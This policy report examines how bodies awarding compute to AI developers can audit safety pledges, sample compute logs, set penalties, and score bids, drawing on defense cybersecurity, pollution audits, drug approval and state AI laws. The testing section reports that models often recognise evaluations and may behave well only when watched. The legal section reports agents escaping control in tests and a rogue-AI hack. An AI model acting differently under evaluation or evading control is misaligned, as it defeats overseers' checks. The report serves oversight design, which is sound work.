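The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 assessment firms that The Cyber AB had authorized. All 11 had met ten of the twelve entry requirements. But The Cyber AB had authorized four firms without verifying that their quality control leads held the required certificate, and two without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file. It hadn't adequately verified for any of the 11 that a certified assessor and a certified quality lead worked for the firm. The auditors blamed the DoD for having no process to check The Cyber AB's decisions. The gaps they found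 were in the vetting of firms, and don't show that assessors passed contractors who should have failed.

In March 2026, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* reported that the Pentagon, which buys from about 200,000 companies, hadn't worked out what it would do if there were too few private assessors. Officials told GAO that they could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. According to Secureframe, by the end of that month there were 103 authorized assessment firms, and 1,074 contractors held a certificate at the level that usually requires an assessment by one of them.

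The Pentagon suspended outside certification on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to start appearing widely in contracts. Troutman (2026), a law firm, quotes the department's reasons as "prohibitive compliance costs, severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity, and complex regulatory timelines." The department also wanted to attract more small companies. The U.S. Small Business Administration put the cost for a small firm at up to about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. If those estimates are comparable, roughly two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor, because most of the money goes toward requirements that contractors had already promised to meet.

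Ramish and Prince (2026) point out in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the suspension removed the independent check but left the requirement for full compliance in place. Self-assessments continued, along with what the office of the DoD's chief information officer calls "select government-led assessments." The strictest of these, the "High" assessment, includes a demonstration that the contractor's controls work as its security plan describes (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

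A task force set out to review the program within 60 days. It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since many came from companies that would have had to pay. The Cyber AB, which also has an obvious interest, told the task force that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification." Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, said in September that the program needed to rely less on checks made at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October. These steps are a plan for reform and don't yet replace outside certification.

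Most of the reasons for the suspension don't apply to compute. A $600,000 bill can drive a small machine shop out of defense work, but it is trivial for a developer about to receive chips worth hundreds of millions. An awarding body would also inspect only a handful of winners instead of tens of thousands. The shortage of assessors does apply, because few people understand leading AI models well enough to inspect a developer's work, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

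### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under CMMC, the contractor picks and pays its assessment firm, so an assessor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

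Gujarat already required its more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also returned to some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group earned more if their readings were accurate.

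Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The engineers measured the same pollutant and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the new system attracting better people can't explain the difference.

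Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with reformed audits, mostly at the worst polluters. This is the more important result for an awarding body, because accurate reports are only a means of getting developers to do more safety work.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, repeat measurements and pay each contributed to the improvement. An awarding body that copies only one of these changes may get a smaller effect. Checking safety research is also very different from checking pollution. An engineer can repeat a smoke measurement and compare the numbers, while two competent researchers might disagree about whether a project counts as safety research.

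The Gujarat case doesn't show that CMMC's assessors were dishonest. If CyberSheath's figure is right, they failed more than a third of contractors on the first attempt, which isn't how the old Gujarat auditors behaved. But it is still safer for the body awarding compute to choose the assessor and fix the fee in advance. The developer can pay the fee, as long as it can't choose who receives it or reduce it after a bad report.

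### What an outsider can check today

No single inspector can check every kind of AI pledge, because each one calls for different skills and access.

| Pledge | Who could check it | Access needed | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a share of compute on safety | Auditors working with AI researchers | Job logs, bills, and the code and results of sampled projects | How much compute the projects used, and whether the sampled ones were safety work |
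| Admit outside testers | The testers themselves | The version due for release, with and without its safeguards | That the tests took place, and how the model behaved in them |
| Protect model weights | Government security specialists, or hackers hired for the purpose | Confidential site visits, access lists and permission to attack | Whether particular defenses worked at the time |
| Pause a training run | The data center's owner or an inspector on site | Power and network readings, job logs and internal test results | Whether a known run at a known site stopped |

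All of this can be done with existing technology, but the developer has to agree to most of the access before the award. Afterward, the developer may object that its code is secret or that an inspector might leak it.

### Following the compute

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 chips for 90 days and pledges 10% of the chips' time to safety research. The chips can supply at most 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 90 × 24), so the developer has pledged 2.16 million chip-hours to safety research.

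The best starting point is the job log from the data center's scheduling software, which assigns work to chips and records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An assessor can add the chip-hours that the developer labeled as safety research to those for all other work, then compare the total with what the chips could have supplied. If the log shows 2.2 million chip-hours of safety work and 20 million of other work, but the chips could not have supplied 22.2 million, the developer must have counted some hours twice or included chips from somewhere else.

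This comparison doesn't catch a developer that labels product work as safety research, because relabeling a job doesn't change the total. The developer also keeps the log and could edit it. Sending the assessor a daily copy would make later edits easy to spot but wouldn't help if the developer entered a false label at the start.

Bills from a cloud provider give an assessor a second record that the developer didn't write. They can confirm how many chips a customer rented and when, but they don't normally show what the chips were used for. A customer may also pay for reserved chips that sit idle. A developer that owns its data centers has no such bills. Some large cloud providers are also major investors in the developers they serve, so an assessor shouldn't treat those providers as fully independent.

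An hour on one chip may provide far more computing than an hour on another. If the developer gives its safety researchers 10% of the chip-hours but on old chips that work a third as fast as the rest, the researchers get only about 3.6% of the computing. The assessor therefore needs to weight each hour by the chip's speed. Power readings can help find chips that a job has reserved but barely uses, though a developer determined to cheat could run pointless calculations on them.

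To find mislabeled work, an assessor has to look at the projects. A fair way to choose them is to pick chip-hours at random from the safety total and examine the job each one belongs to. A job that used a million hours is then a thousand times as likely to come up as one that used a thousand. For each job, the assessor could read the code, ask the researchers what they wanted to find out, and see who used the result. If 20 of 100 picks turned out to be product work, the assessor could estimate that about 20% of the claimed hours were mislabeled, give or take 8 percentage points.

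Shavit (2023) proposed a stronger technical check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights during training. The developer would later hand over its training data and settings, and an inspector would rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they produced the saved weights. This could expose a developer that trained a product model but reported a different job, though it wouldn't show whether an honestly reported job counted as safety research.

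A developer can spend all 2.16 million hours as promised and still do poor research. An assessor could therefore also send a random sample of finished projects to outside researchers and ask whether each project's question was worth studying and whether its method could have answered it. The researchers' opinions will differ, so a poor rating is a weak basis for penalizing the developer, but it would still be useful evidence when the awarding body considers the developer's next bid.

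### Tests that the model may recognize

Outside testers can easily confirm that a developer gave them access, but it is harder for them to know whether that access was enough to find problems. Testers who can only type questions into the finished product will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. To learn what the model could do if someone got around those safeguards, they need a version without safeguards and enough time to try different approaches.

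Testers also need to know that the developer releases the same model they tested. Software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the file that contains a model's weights, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. Testers could record the hash of the model they tested and ask an inspector to compute it again on the servers that customers use. Developers often make small changes before release, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean cheating, but the developer should have to explain the change and perhaps repeat some of the tests.

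A more serious problem is that a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes a test may not change its behavior, but the possibility that it does makes a good result harder to interpret.

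If a model breaks into an off-limits system during a test, the testers have learned something important, whether or not it suspected a test. But if it stays out, they may have learned only how it acts when it thinks someone is watching. Testers can reduce this problem by building tests from records of real work and by comparing the results with what the developer's monitors detect once people use the model. An awarding body should therefore reward a developer for giving testers good access and acting on what they find, because rewarding clean results would give the developer a reason to prefer tests that the model can spot.

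### Security that nobody can publish

An assessor has to inspect a developer's security in confidence, because published details would help thieves. The awarding body could then publish only whether the developer passed and which standard the assessor used.

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of security that could serve as one standard, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. A pledge to reach a named level is easier to judge than a pledge of "strong security," although an assessor still has to decide whether the defenses are good enough for that level.

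The developer should have to show that its defenses work, as in the Pentagon's strictest assessments. An assessor could compare the official list of employees who may read the weights with the log of who has opened the files. Hired hackers could also try to steal a harmless dummy file stored in the same place. If they succeed, the developer has a problem to fix, but even if they fail, a foreign intelligence service with more time and money might still succeed. The result may also be out of date as soon as the developer changes its network. Repeating the attack without notice would help keep the result current, but it wouldn't show whether a more capable attacker could get in.

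### Seeing a training run stop

To check whether a developer has kept a promise to pause, someone has to confirm that the danger the developer named has appeared, and then that the work has stopped.

The first is probably harder, because the danger usually appears in the developer's own tests. A developer that would rather not pause can delay a test or decide the result isn't clear enough. The agreement could require it to run certain tests on fixed dates and send the raw results to an assessor within a few days. The developer could still run weak tests, so the assessor should also be able to choose some of the tests.

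An inspector can verify a pause at one site much more reliably than a pause across the whole company. It is comparatively easy to see that a large run has stopped, because the site's power use and the data traffic between its chips would both fall sharply. An inspector with access to the job log could confirm which run it was. But the developer could continue the work on chips it rents elsewhere, or start another run that differs only in name. Experiments on a few hundred chips might also continue unnoticed.

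OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 would have been a good time to run this kind of check. With meters and logs already in place, an assessor could have confirmed within days how much work had stopped.

An awarding body could also hold an unannounced drill, asking the developer to stop a training run for a few hours. This would show whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a run and whether the inspector can tell that it has stopped. If 10,000 chips cost $3 an hour each, a six-hour stop would cost $180,000. The drill wouldn't show whether the developer would accept a six-month pause while its rivals kept going.

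### How many checks are enough

Nobody can examine every job in a three-year award, so assessors have to sample. If a breach is visible in a share $q$ of periods, and the assessor checks $n$ periods at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

The formula calculates the chance that every check misses the breach. Suppose a developer uses safety chips for product work in 20% of weeks. A check of one random week has an 80% chance of missing the breach. Ten checks all miss it with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, so the assessor has about an 89% chance of catching it. Fourteen checks would raise that to more than 95%.

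Rare breaches are much harder to catch. If the developer misuses the chips in only 5% of weeks, ten checks have a 40% chance of catching it, and the assessor would need 59 checks for a 95% chance. This may be acceptable for a research pledge, because a breach that rare also does less damage, but it isn't for model weights, which a thief needs to copy only once.

The formula assumes that an inspector who checks during a bad week recognizes the breach. If inspectors notice only half of the breaches they see, the effective $q$ falls from 20% to 10%, and ten checks have a 0.65 probability of catching at least one breach. Better inspectors can then help more than extra visits. An inspector who spots every breach would do about as well in five checks as the weaker inspector does in ten.

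The checks must also be random and hard to predict. If the developer knows which weeks the assessor will examine, it can behave well in those weeks and the formula no longer applies. Acea randomized both its sites and its inspectors for this reason. Surprise is easier when checking compute, because the logs are stored and an assessor can wait until the end of a quarter to choose which weeks to examine. For a security inspection, the assessor must arrive unannounced, since a log may not show a door left open.

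More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer, ten checks give an 18% chance of at least one false accusation. The awarding body should therefore investigate a single bad result further, and let the developer reply, before taking any chips away.

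## Making a broken pledge costly

Catching a breach achieves little if the developer loses nothing by it. A developer that cares only about money will break its pledge when it saves more than it expects to pay:

$$S > P \times d \times e$$

Here $S$ is the saving, $P$ is the penalty, $d$ is the chance that somebody detects the breach, and $e$ is the chance that the awarding body then makes the developer pay. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. Suppose a developer can save $40 million by moving chips it pledged to safety work to a product. If the chance of detection is 0.5 and the chance of enforcement is 0.4, the developer can expect to pay the penalty for only one breach in five, so the penalty must exceed $200 million to make the breach unprofitable.

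Better checking and faster enforcement reduce the penalty needed. If the two chances rise to 0.9 and 0.8, a penalty of $56 million is enough. Delay raises the penalty needed. If a developer discounts future money by 10% a year and expects to pay in five years, it takes at least $322 million to deter it.

The penalty should also grow with the breach. Under a flat penalty, a developer that misses its target by one chip-hour pays no more if it misses the target completely. Suppose a developer pledged 2.16 million chip-hours and saves $3 for each hour it diverts. With the original chances, the penalty has to exceed $15 per missing hour, or $50 if an hour of product work is worth $10 to the developer.

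The inequality leaves out reputation and managers who would keep their word even without a penalty. It also treats the company as one person, although the executive who breaks the pledge may have left before the company is penalized.

### Six tools

| Tool | What a breach costs the developer | How the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery before the award | It doesn't win | Some work is impossible without the award, and losing bidders pay for work too |
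| Staged release | The batches still to come | Nothing is left to withhold after the last batch |
| Performance bond | Money that a third party is holding | Tying up the money may drive away smaller bidders |
| Clawback | Chips or money it has already received | It can't return compute it has used |
| Exclusion from later awards | Future business | It may not need this awarding body again |
| Personal certification | An executive's money or liberty | Prosecutors must prove what the executive knew |

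Where possible, it is best to have bidders fulfill their pledges before the award, because then no penalty is needed. A bidder can hire a safety team, build a testing tool or pass a security inspection before it receives any chips. But it can't show in advance that it will pause a dangerous model two years later.

Staged release and a bond each compensate for the other's weaknesses. Suppose an award would earn a developer $200 million more than it could earn with chips from elsewhere, and the awarding body delivers it in five equal batches. The developer can save $8 million per batch by ignoring its pledge, or $40 million in all. Suppose also that the awarding body detects half of all breaches and acts on 80% of those, because it only has to stop a delivery.

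If the developer breaks its pledge during the fourth batch, it saves $8 million but has a 40% chance of losing a batch worth $40 million. The expected loss is $16 million, so the breach doesn't pay. Earlier breaches are even less attractive, because more batches remain. During the fifth batch the developer has no later batch to lose, so the awarding body needs a bond of more than $20 million. That is a tenth of the $200 million penalty in the first example.

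This depends heavily on how easily the developer can get chips elsewhere. If another provider would supply them for slightly more, each batch might save the developer only $2 million, and the threat to withhold it would not be a deterrent. Batches also don't suit a developer that needs every chip at once for a single training run. In that case, the awarding body could hand over all the chips and renew access to them each quarter.

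The wording of a bond matters as much as its size. If the bond pays out when the assessor certifies a breach, the awarding body gets the money within weeks and the developer has to sue to recover it. If the awarding body must first prove its losses in court, the bond is little better than an ordinary penalty. Bonds are expensive for firms that borrow at high rates. At 8% interest, a $20 million bond costs $1.6 million a year and a $200 million bond $16 million.

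Clawback works poorly for compute because the developer keeps whatever it has already made with the chips. An awarding body can shut down a data center, but the model trained there still exists and may be on servers in another country. The agreement should therefore provide for repayment in money as well as the return of chips.

Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false one. The first chief executive to face the charge, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 despite a huge accounting fraud at the company. Certification may still make executives ask more questions before they sign. It works better for statements about the past, such as "we used 2.16 million chip-hours on safety research last quarter," than for promises, since a promise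 isn't false merely because the company later breaks it.

### Deposits and permits in renewable energy auctions

Governments that buy renewable power through auctions often choose winners years before their wind farms can produce any, so they have had to learn how to deter winners from abandoning their projects. Britain began holding these auctions in 1990 under the Non-Fossil Fuel Obligation, with no financial penalty for failing to build. Winners built only about a third of the capacity they had won. Many couldn't get planning permission, and others had bid too low to make a profit.

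Germany ran something close to an accidental experiment in 2017, when it introduced auctions for onshore wind farms. Bidders normally needed a building permit and a deposit of €30 per kilowatt, roughly 2% of the cost of a wind farm. To help local groups compete, the rules let "citizens' energy companies" bid without a permit, pay half the deposit at first and take two years longer to build. Professional developers quickly helped set up companies that qualified. Citizens' energy companies won more than 90% of the capacity, and the average winning price fell by a third between the first round and the third.

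Most of that capacity was never built under those contracts. From 2018 Germany required every bidder to have a permit, and winners built far more of the capacity they won. But several later rounds attracted too few bids to fill the capacity on offer, and prices rose. Stricter entry rules explain only part of this, because German authorities were also issuing permits very slowly.

The permit probably mattered more than the deposit, since 2% of the cost is a small sum to lose on a project that has become unprofitable. But the 2017 rules changed the permit, deposit and deadline together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

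If the penalty for breaking a contract is too small, companies may choose to pay it. In Massachusetts in 2023, the developers of two offshore wind farms decided that rising costs had made their contracts unprofitable. The owner of Commonwealth Wind paid $48 million to leave its contracts, and the owners of SouthCoast Wind paid about $60 million. These penalties were small compared with the billions of dollars each project would have cost to build. The state let both bid again, and in 2024 it selected SouthCoast Wind a second time.

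These cases suggest that a demanding entry requirement would work better for compute than a large deposit. A bidder that already has a working safety team and a secure data center is like a wind developer that already has a permit. The drawback is that fewer bidders would qualify, which is a more serious problem for an awarding body that starts with five than for a country that starts with hundreds.

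### Drug companies that owed a trial

American drug regulation offers a closer parallel, because the company gets approval first and does the promised research afterward. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumors. In return, the company promises a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out diligently.

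In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. A few trials were more than five years late. These figures leave out trials that finished late, so the share of companies that ever ran late was probably higher. Some delays were not the company's fault, since patients for rare-disease trials are hard to find.

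The FDA seldom carried out its threat. In 1996 it approved midodrine for people who faint because their blood pressure drops when they stand. By 2010 the drug's makers still hadn't supplied adequate proof that it worked, so the agency proposed to withdraw it. Patients and doctors who relied on the drug protested, and the FDA backed down within weeks.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. The FDA can now make a company start the trial while the company still needs approval. Enrolling patients is also easier then, because they have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once their doctors can prescribe the drug. Companies must now also report on their progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

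Starting a confirmatory trial before a drug is approved doesn't always lead to quick withdrawal if the drug doesn't work. The confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, began in 2009, two years before the drug's approval. Results showing that it didn't work weren't reported until 2019. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal, which the FDA completed in 2023.

An awarding body could copy the 2022 law by withholding the first chips until the promised safety research has started, with named staff and a first project that an assessor has seen. It should also ask for progress reports, because a developer can start a project and then give it too few chips.

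### Why threats go unused

Awarding bodies often fail to collect penalties they are owed, sometimes because the courts are too slow. Acea never enforced the penalties in its contracts for this reason. A bond that pays out on an assessor's decision avoids this delay, as does withholding the next batch.

An awarding body may also need the winner more than the winner needs it. A ministry that runs its benefits system on a developer's model is in the FDA's position with midodrine, since ending the contract would first hurt the people who depend on the system. The ministry can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier ready, but it has to pay for that before knowing whether it will need one.

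Governments also change their minds. A new administration revoked the order offering federal land for data centers, along with its safety terms, within six months. A long agreement with a private escrow agent may survive an election better than a policy that officials must keep enforcing, though no contract can make a future government want the safety work.

Very large penalties can deter less than moderate ones, because officials hesitate to use them. Suppose an awarding body raises its penalty from $200 million to $1 billion, and the chance of enforcement drops from 0.4 to 0.05 because officials fear bankrupting the developer. With a detection chance of 0.5, the expected penalty falls from $40 million to $25 million. Smaller penalties that increase with each failure are easier to believe. A developer might lose part of its bond after the first missed quarter, wait longer for a batch of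 chips after the second, and lose the award only after a long failure.

### What taking back compute would do

Musk's condition on Colossus 1 relied on the threat to reclaim chips, but a provider that carried out such a threat would lose money and might hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If 10,000 chips rent for $3 an hour each, they earn $720,000 a day, so leaving them idle for 30 days while a new tenant moves in would cost the provider $21.6 million. The loss nearly disappears when chips are scarce, but in a glut the provider may not find a new tenant for months.

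Customers could suffer more than the provider. A developer that loses a third of its chips will probably cut research before it cuts service to paying customers. Safety research may go first, which would defeat the purpose of the penalty. If cutting research doesn't free enough chips, hospitals and companies that rely on the model could lose service with little warning.

An awarding body can limit the damage by saying in advance which chips it would take back. It could start with those used to train new models, leave enough to serve existing customers for a fixed period, and protect the share reserved for safety work. This makes the threat smaller but more believable. It also targets what a developer in a race values most, the ability to build its next model. This works only if the provider can distinguish training from serving customers, and the developer will have reasons to make that difficult.

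### What the law adds in December 2026

Besides any penalties in a contract, several laws let governments punish a developer for breaking a safety promise or misleading people about one, though none was written for promises made to win compute.

| Law | Does it bind a firm to its own promise? | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act (US) | Only if a knowingly false statement helped the firm get federal money or property | Three times the government's loss, plus a sum for each false claim | Several cybersecurity settlements; none known over an AI safety pledge |
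| SB 53 (California) | Yes, to its published safety framework | $1 million per violation | No penalty known; a watchdog alleges breaches |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, to its published safety framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Indirectly, through the safety framework that the code requires | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine known; fining powers began in August 2026 |
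| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | Only if breaking the promise makes it deceptive or unfair to consumers | Usually no fine for a first deception; over $50,000 per violation of a later order | Demands for documents in October 2026 |

**The False Claims Act** has the strongest penalties for a bidder that lied to win a federal award. The government has to show that the bidder knew a statement was false, or never intended to keep its promise, and that the statement mattered to the decision. A bidder that breaks a promise because it was sincerely overoptimistic is therefore not liable under the act. The act doesn't help a private provider such as SpaceX.

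The False Claims Act's most useful feature for detection is that it lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), MORSECORP's head of security started the case against the company. The paper counts it as the seventh whistleblower case in a Justice Department drive against false cybersecurity claims. A safety researcher who sees product work labeled as safety research could sue in the same way if federal money or property paid for the chips.

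**SB 53**, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a public pledge enforceable. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law enforces the current version of a promise rather than the original.

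The penalty is small for companies of this size. A California Legislature analysis records that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the law passed. Even if detection and enforcement were certain, a developer that saves $40 million would have to commit 40 violations before the expected penalties matched its savings. With the chances of detection and enforcement in the first example, it would have to commit 200.

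OpenAI may become the first test. In May 2026 it published a framework for SB 53 in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company published no such ratings for its next three releases, including Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident it complied and points to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did assess the models.

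The group has a good case on the facts reported, because a framework that promises ratings is easy to compare with documents that contain none. OpenAI might answer that it rated the models internally and never promised to publish the results, so the framework's exact wording will matter. If a court counted one violation per release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

SB 53 did not cover the summer's most serious failure, the attack on Hugging Face. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason, shown in the legislative analysis, is that lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen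 SB 53 after the hack*). It wants changes including independent audits and shutdown controls.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older and broader statutes. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies." The state wants court orders, the return of any improperly obtained money, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

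The total will depend on what the court counts. If it counts eighty incidents against each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counts every misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. An awarding body should avoid this uncertainty in its own agreements by defining the unit it will count, such as a missing chip-hour or a late report.

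**The RAISE Act** is New York's version of the California law. Davis Polk notes that large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Lawmakers cut this act's maximum penalties too, to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The higher penalty for repeat violations at least gives a company some reason to correct a first violation. On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

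Illinois has passed a similar law, and all three could lose force if the federal government intervenes. President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported that the White House has also urged Congress to override such laws. A developer that expects these efforts to succeed will assign a low value to $e$.

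**The EU AI Act** carries the largest fines for a big developer, up to $1.5 billion for a company with worldwide sales of $50 billion. Companies can show that they meet the act's safety duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and carry it out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that ignores its framework loses its easiest proof that it obeyed the act, though breaking the code isn't an offense in itself. Much of the framework may stay confidential, so outsiders can't always compare it with what the company does.

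**The Federal Trade Commission** can act when a company deceives consumers, and a false public promise about safety could count as deception. The agency's investigation of AI companies became public on September 30, 2026, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, and plans to make top executives testify.

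The agency uses these demands to gather evidence, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If it finds deception, it usually starts by ordering the company to stop, and it can fine the company only for violating that order. Facebook paid a $5 billion fine in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 order. For a company's first broken promise, though, the main legal consequences are publicity and years of supervision.

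### Proposals for stronger penalties

Some proposals would replace pledges with legal duties. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would work like staged release, because the government would act while the company still needed permission. If such duties became law, awarding bodies should stop giving credit for promises to meet them.

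David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out rivals, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Whether he is right depends less on Amodei's motives than on which companies the final text would burden. The charge has some force for fixed costs. If outside testing and resident evaluators cost every company $50 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a new competitor might give up. A threshold like the one in California and New York, which puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, would remove much of that problem. The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, since it would first slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

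Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable precautions, whereas under ordinary negligence law they are liable only if they hadn't. Tech Policy Press gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can injure people even when everyone is careful. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models, including those with publicly released weights. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective. Supporters think this would make companies look for dangers before a release, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

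In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect makes sense if developers would rather run a service themselves than pay for harm their customers cause with a model.

Strict liability is also a poor way to enforce a pledge, because it makes a developer pay for the harm it causes whether or not it kept its promises. A developer that diverts all its safety compute pays nothing if no accident follows. And no company can pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion in damage, its owners lose at most a tenth of that amount, so they have too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

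## A worked award with three bidders

Suppose a public body is awarding 50 million GPU-hours to one developer. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the award equals about 5,700 chips running for a year. Three developers bid the same price, and all meet the minimum standard for protecting model weights, so the decision depends on how much of the compute each pledges to safety research. All the numbers here are illustrative.

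Bidder A promises 20% and has delivered half of what it promised in the past. Bidder B promises 10% and has delivered 90% of what it promised. Bidder C is a new company that promises 25% and has no record.

### Scoring the bids

C wins if the awarding body takes the promises at face value. To discount each promise by the bidder's past delivery rate, the body needs a rate for C, so it copies Acea and uses the other bidders' average, 0.7. It then tries capping each bidder's credit at 15%, and finally tries a lower rate for newcomers.

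| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise at face value | 20 | 10 | 25 | C |
| Promise times delivery rate, with C at 0.7 | 10 | 9 | 17.5 | C |
| Same, with credit capped at a 15% promise | 7.5 | 9 | 10.5 | C |
| Same cap, with C at 0.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 | B |

The cap moves B ahead of A, but C keeps winning until the body lowers the newcomer rate. With a 15% cap, C beats B only if that rate is above 60%, and the two tie at exactly 60%, the starting estimate suggested earlier for newcomers. Because nobody knows C's true rate, the officials who choose the number in effect choose the winner.

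Other reasonable choices also change the result. If B's 90% comes from only ten pledges, adding the 60% starting estimate as four more pledges lowers its rate to 81% and its score to 8.1. C then wins if its rate is above about 54%. But if the body sets the cap at 12% and uses B's 90% without adjustment, B wins even if C's rate is 70%.

If C is assigned the average rate, its score also depends on who else bids. If A drops out, the average is B's own 0.9, and C's score rises to 13.5. If a fourth developer with a rate of 0.1 enters, the average falls to 0.5 and C loses to B, although neither has changed its bid. B could even encourage a rival with no chance of winning to bid, just to lower C's score. Announcing a fixed newcomer rate before anyone bids is safer.

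### Fairness to newcomers

C can fairly complain about a rate of 0.5, because it has never broken a promise and would get the same rate as A, which has delivered only half of what it promised. Under *15.305 Proposal evaluation* in the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), an agency may not rate a bidder with no record "favorably or unfavorably" on past performance, and must explain in advance how it will evaluate such bidders. In a bid protest described in SmallGovCon's *GAO*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) held that an agency had broken this rule by excluding a bidder solely because its rating was neutral.

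The rule is hard to apply to a formula that multiplies promises by delivery rates, because no rate is neutral. A rate of 0.7 places C ahead of A but behind B. Leaving the rate out would favor C the most, because C would get full credit for its promise.

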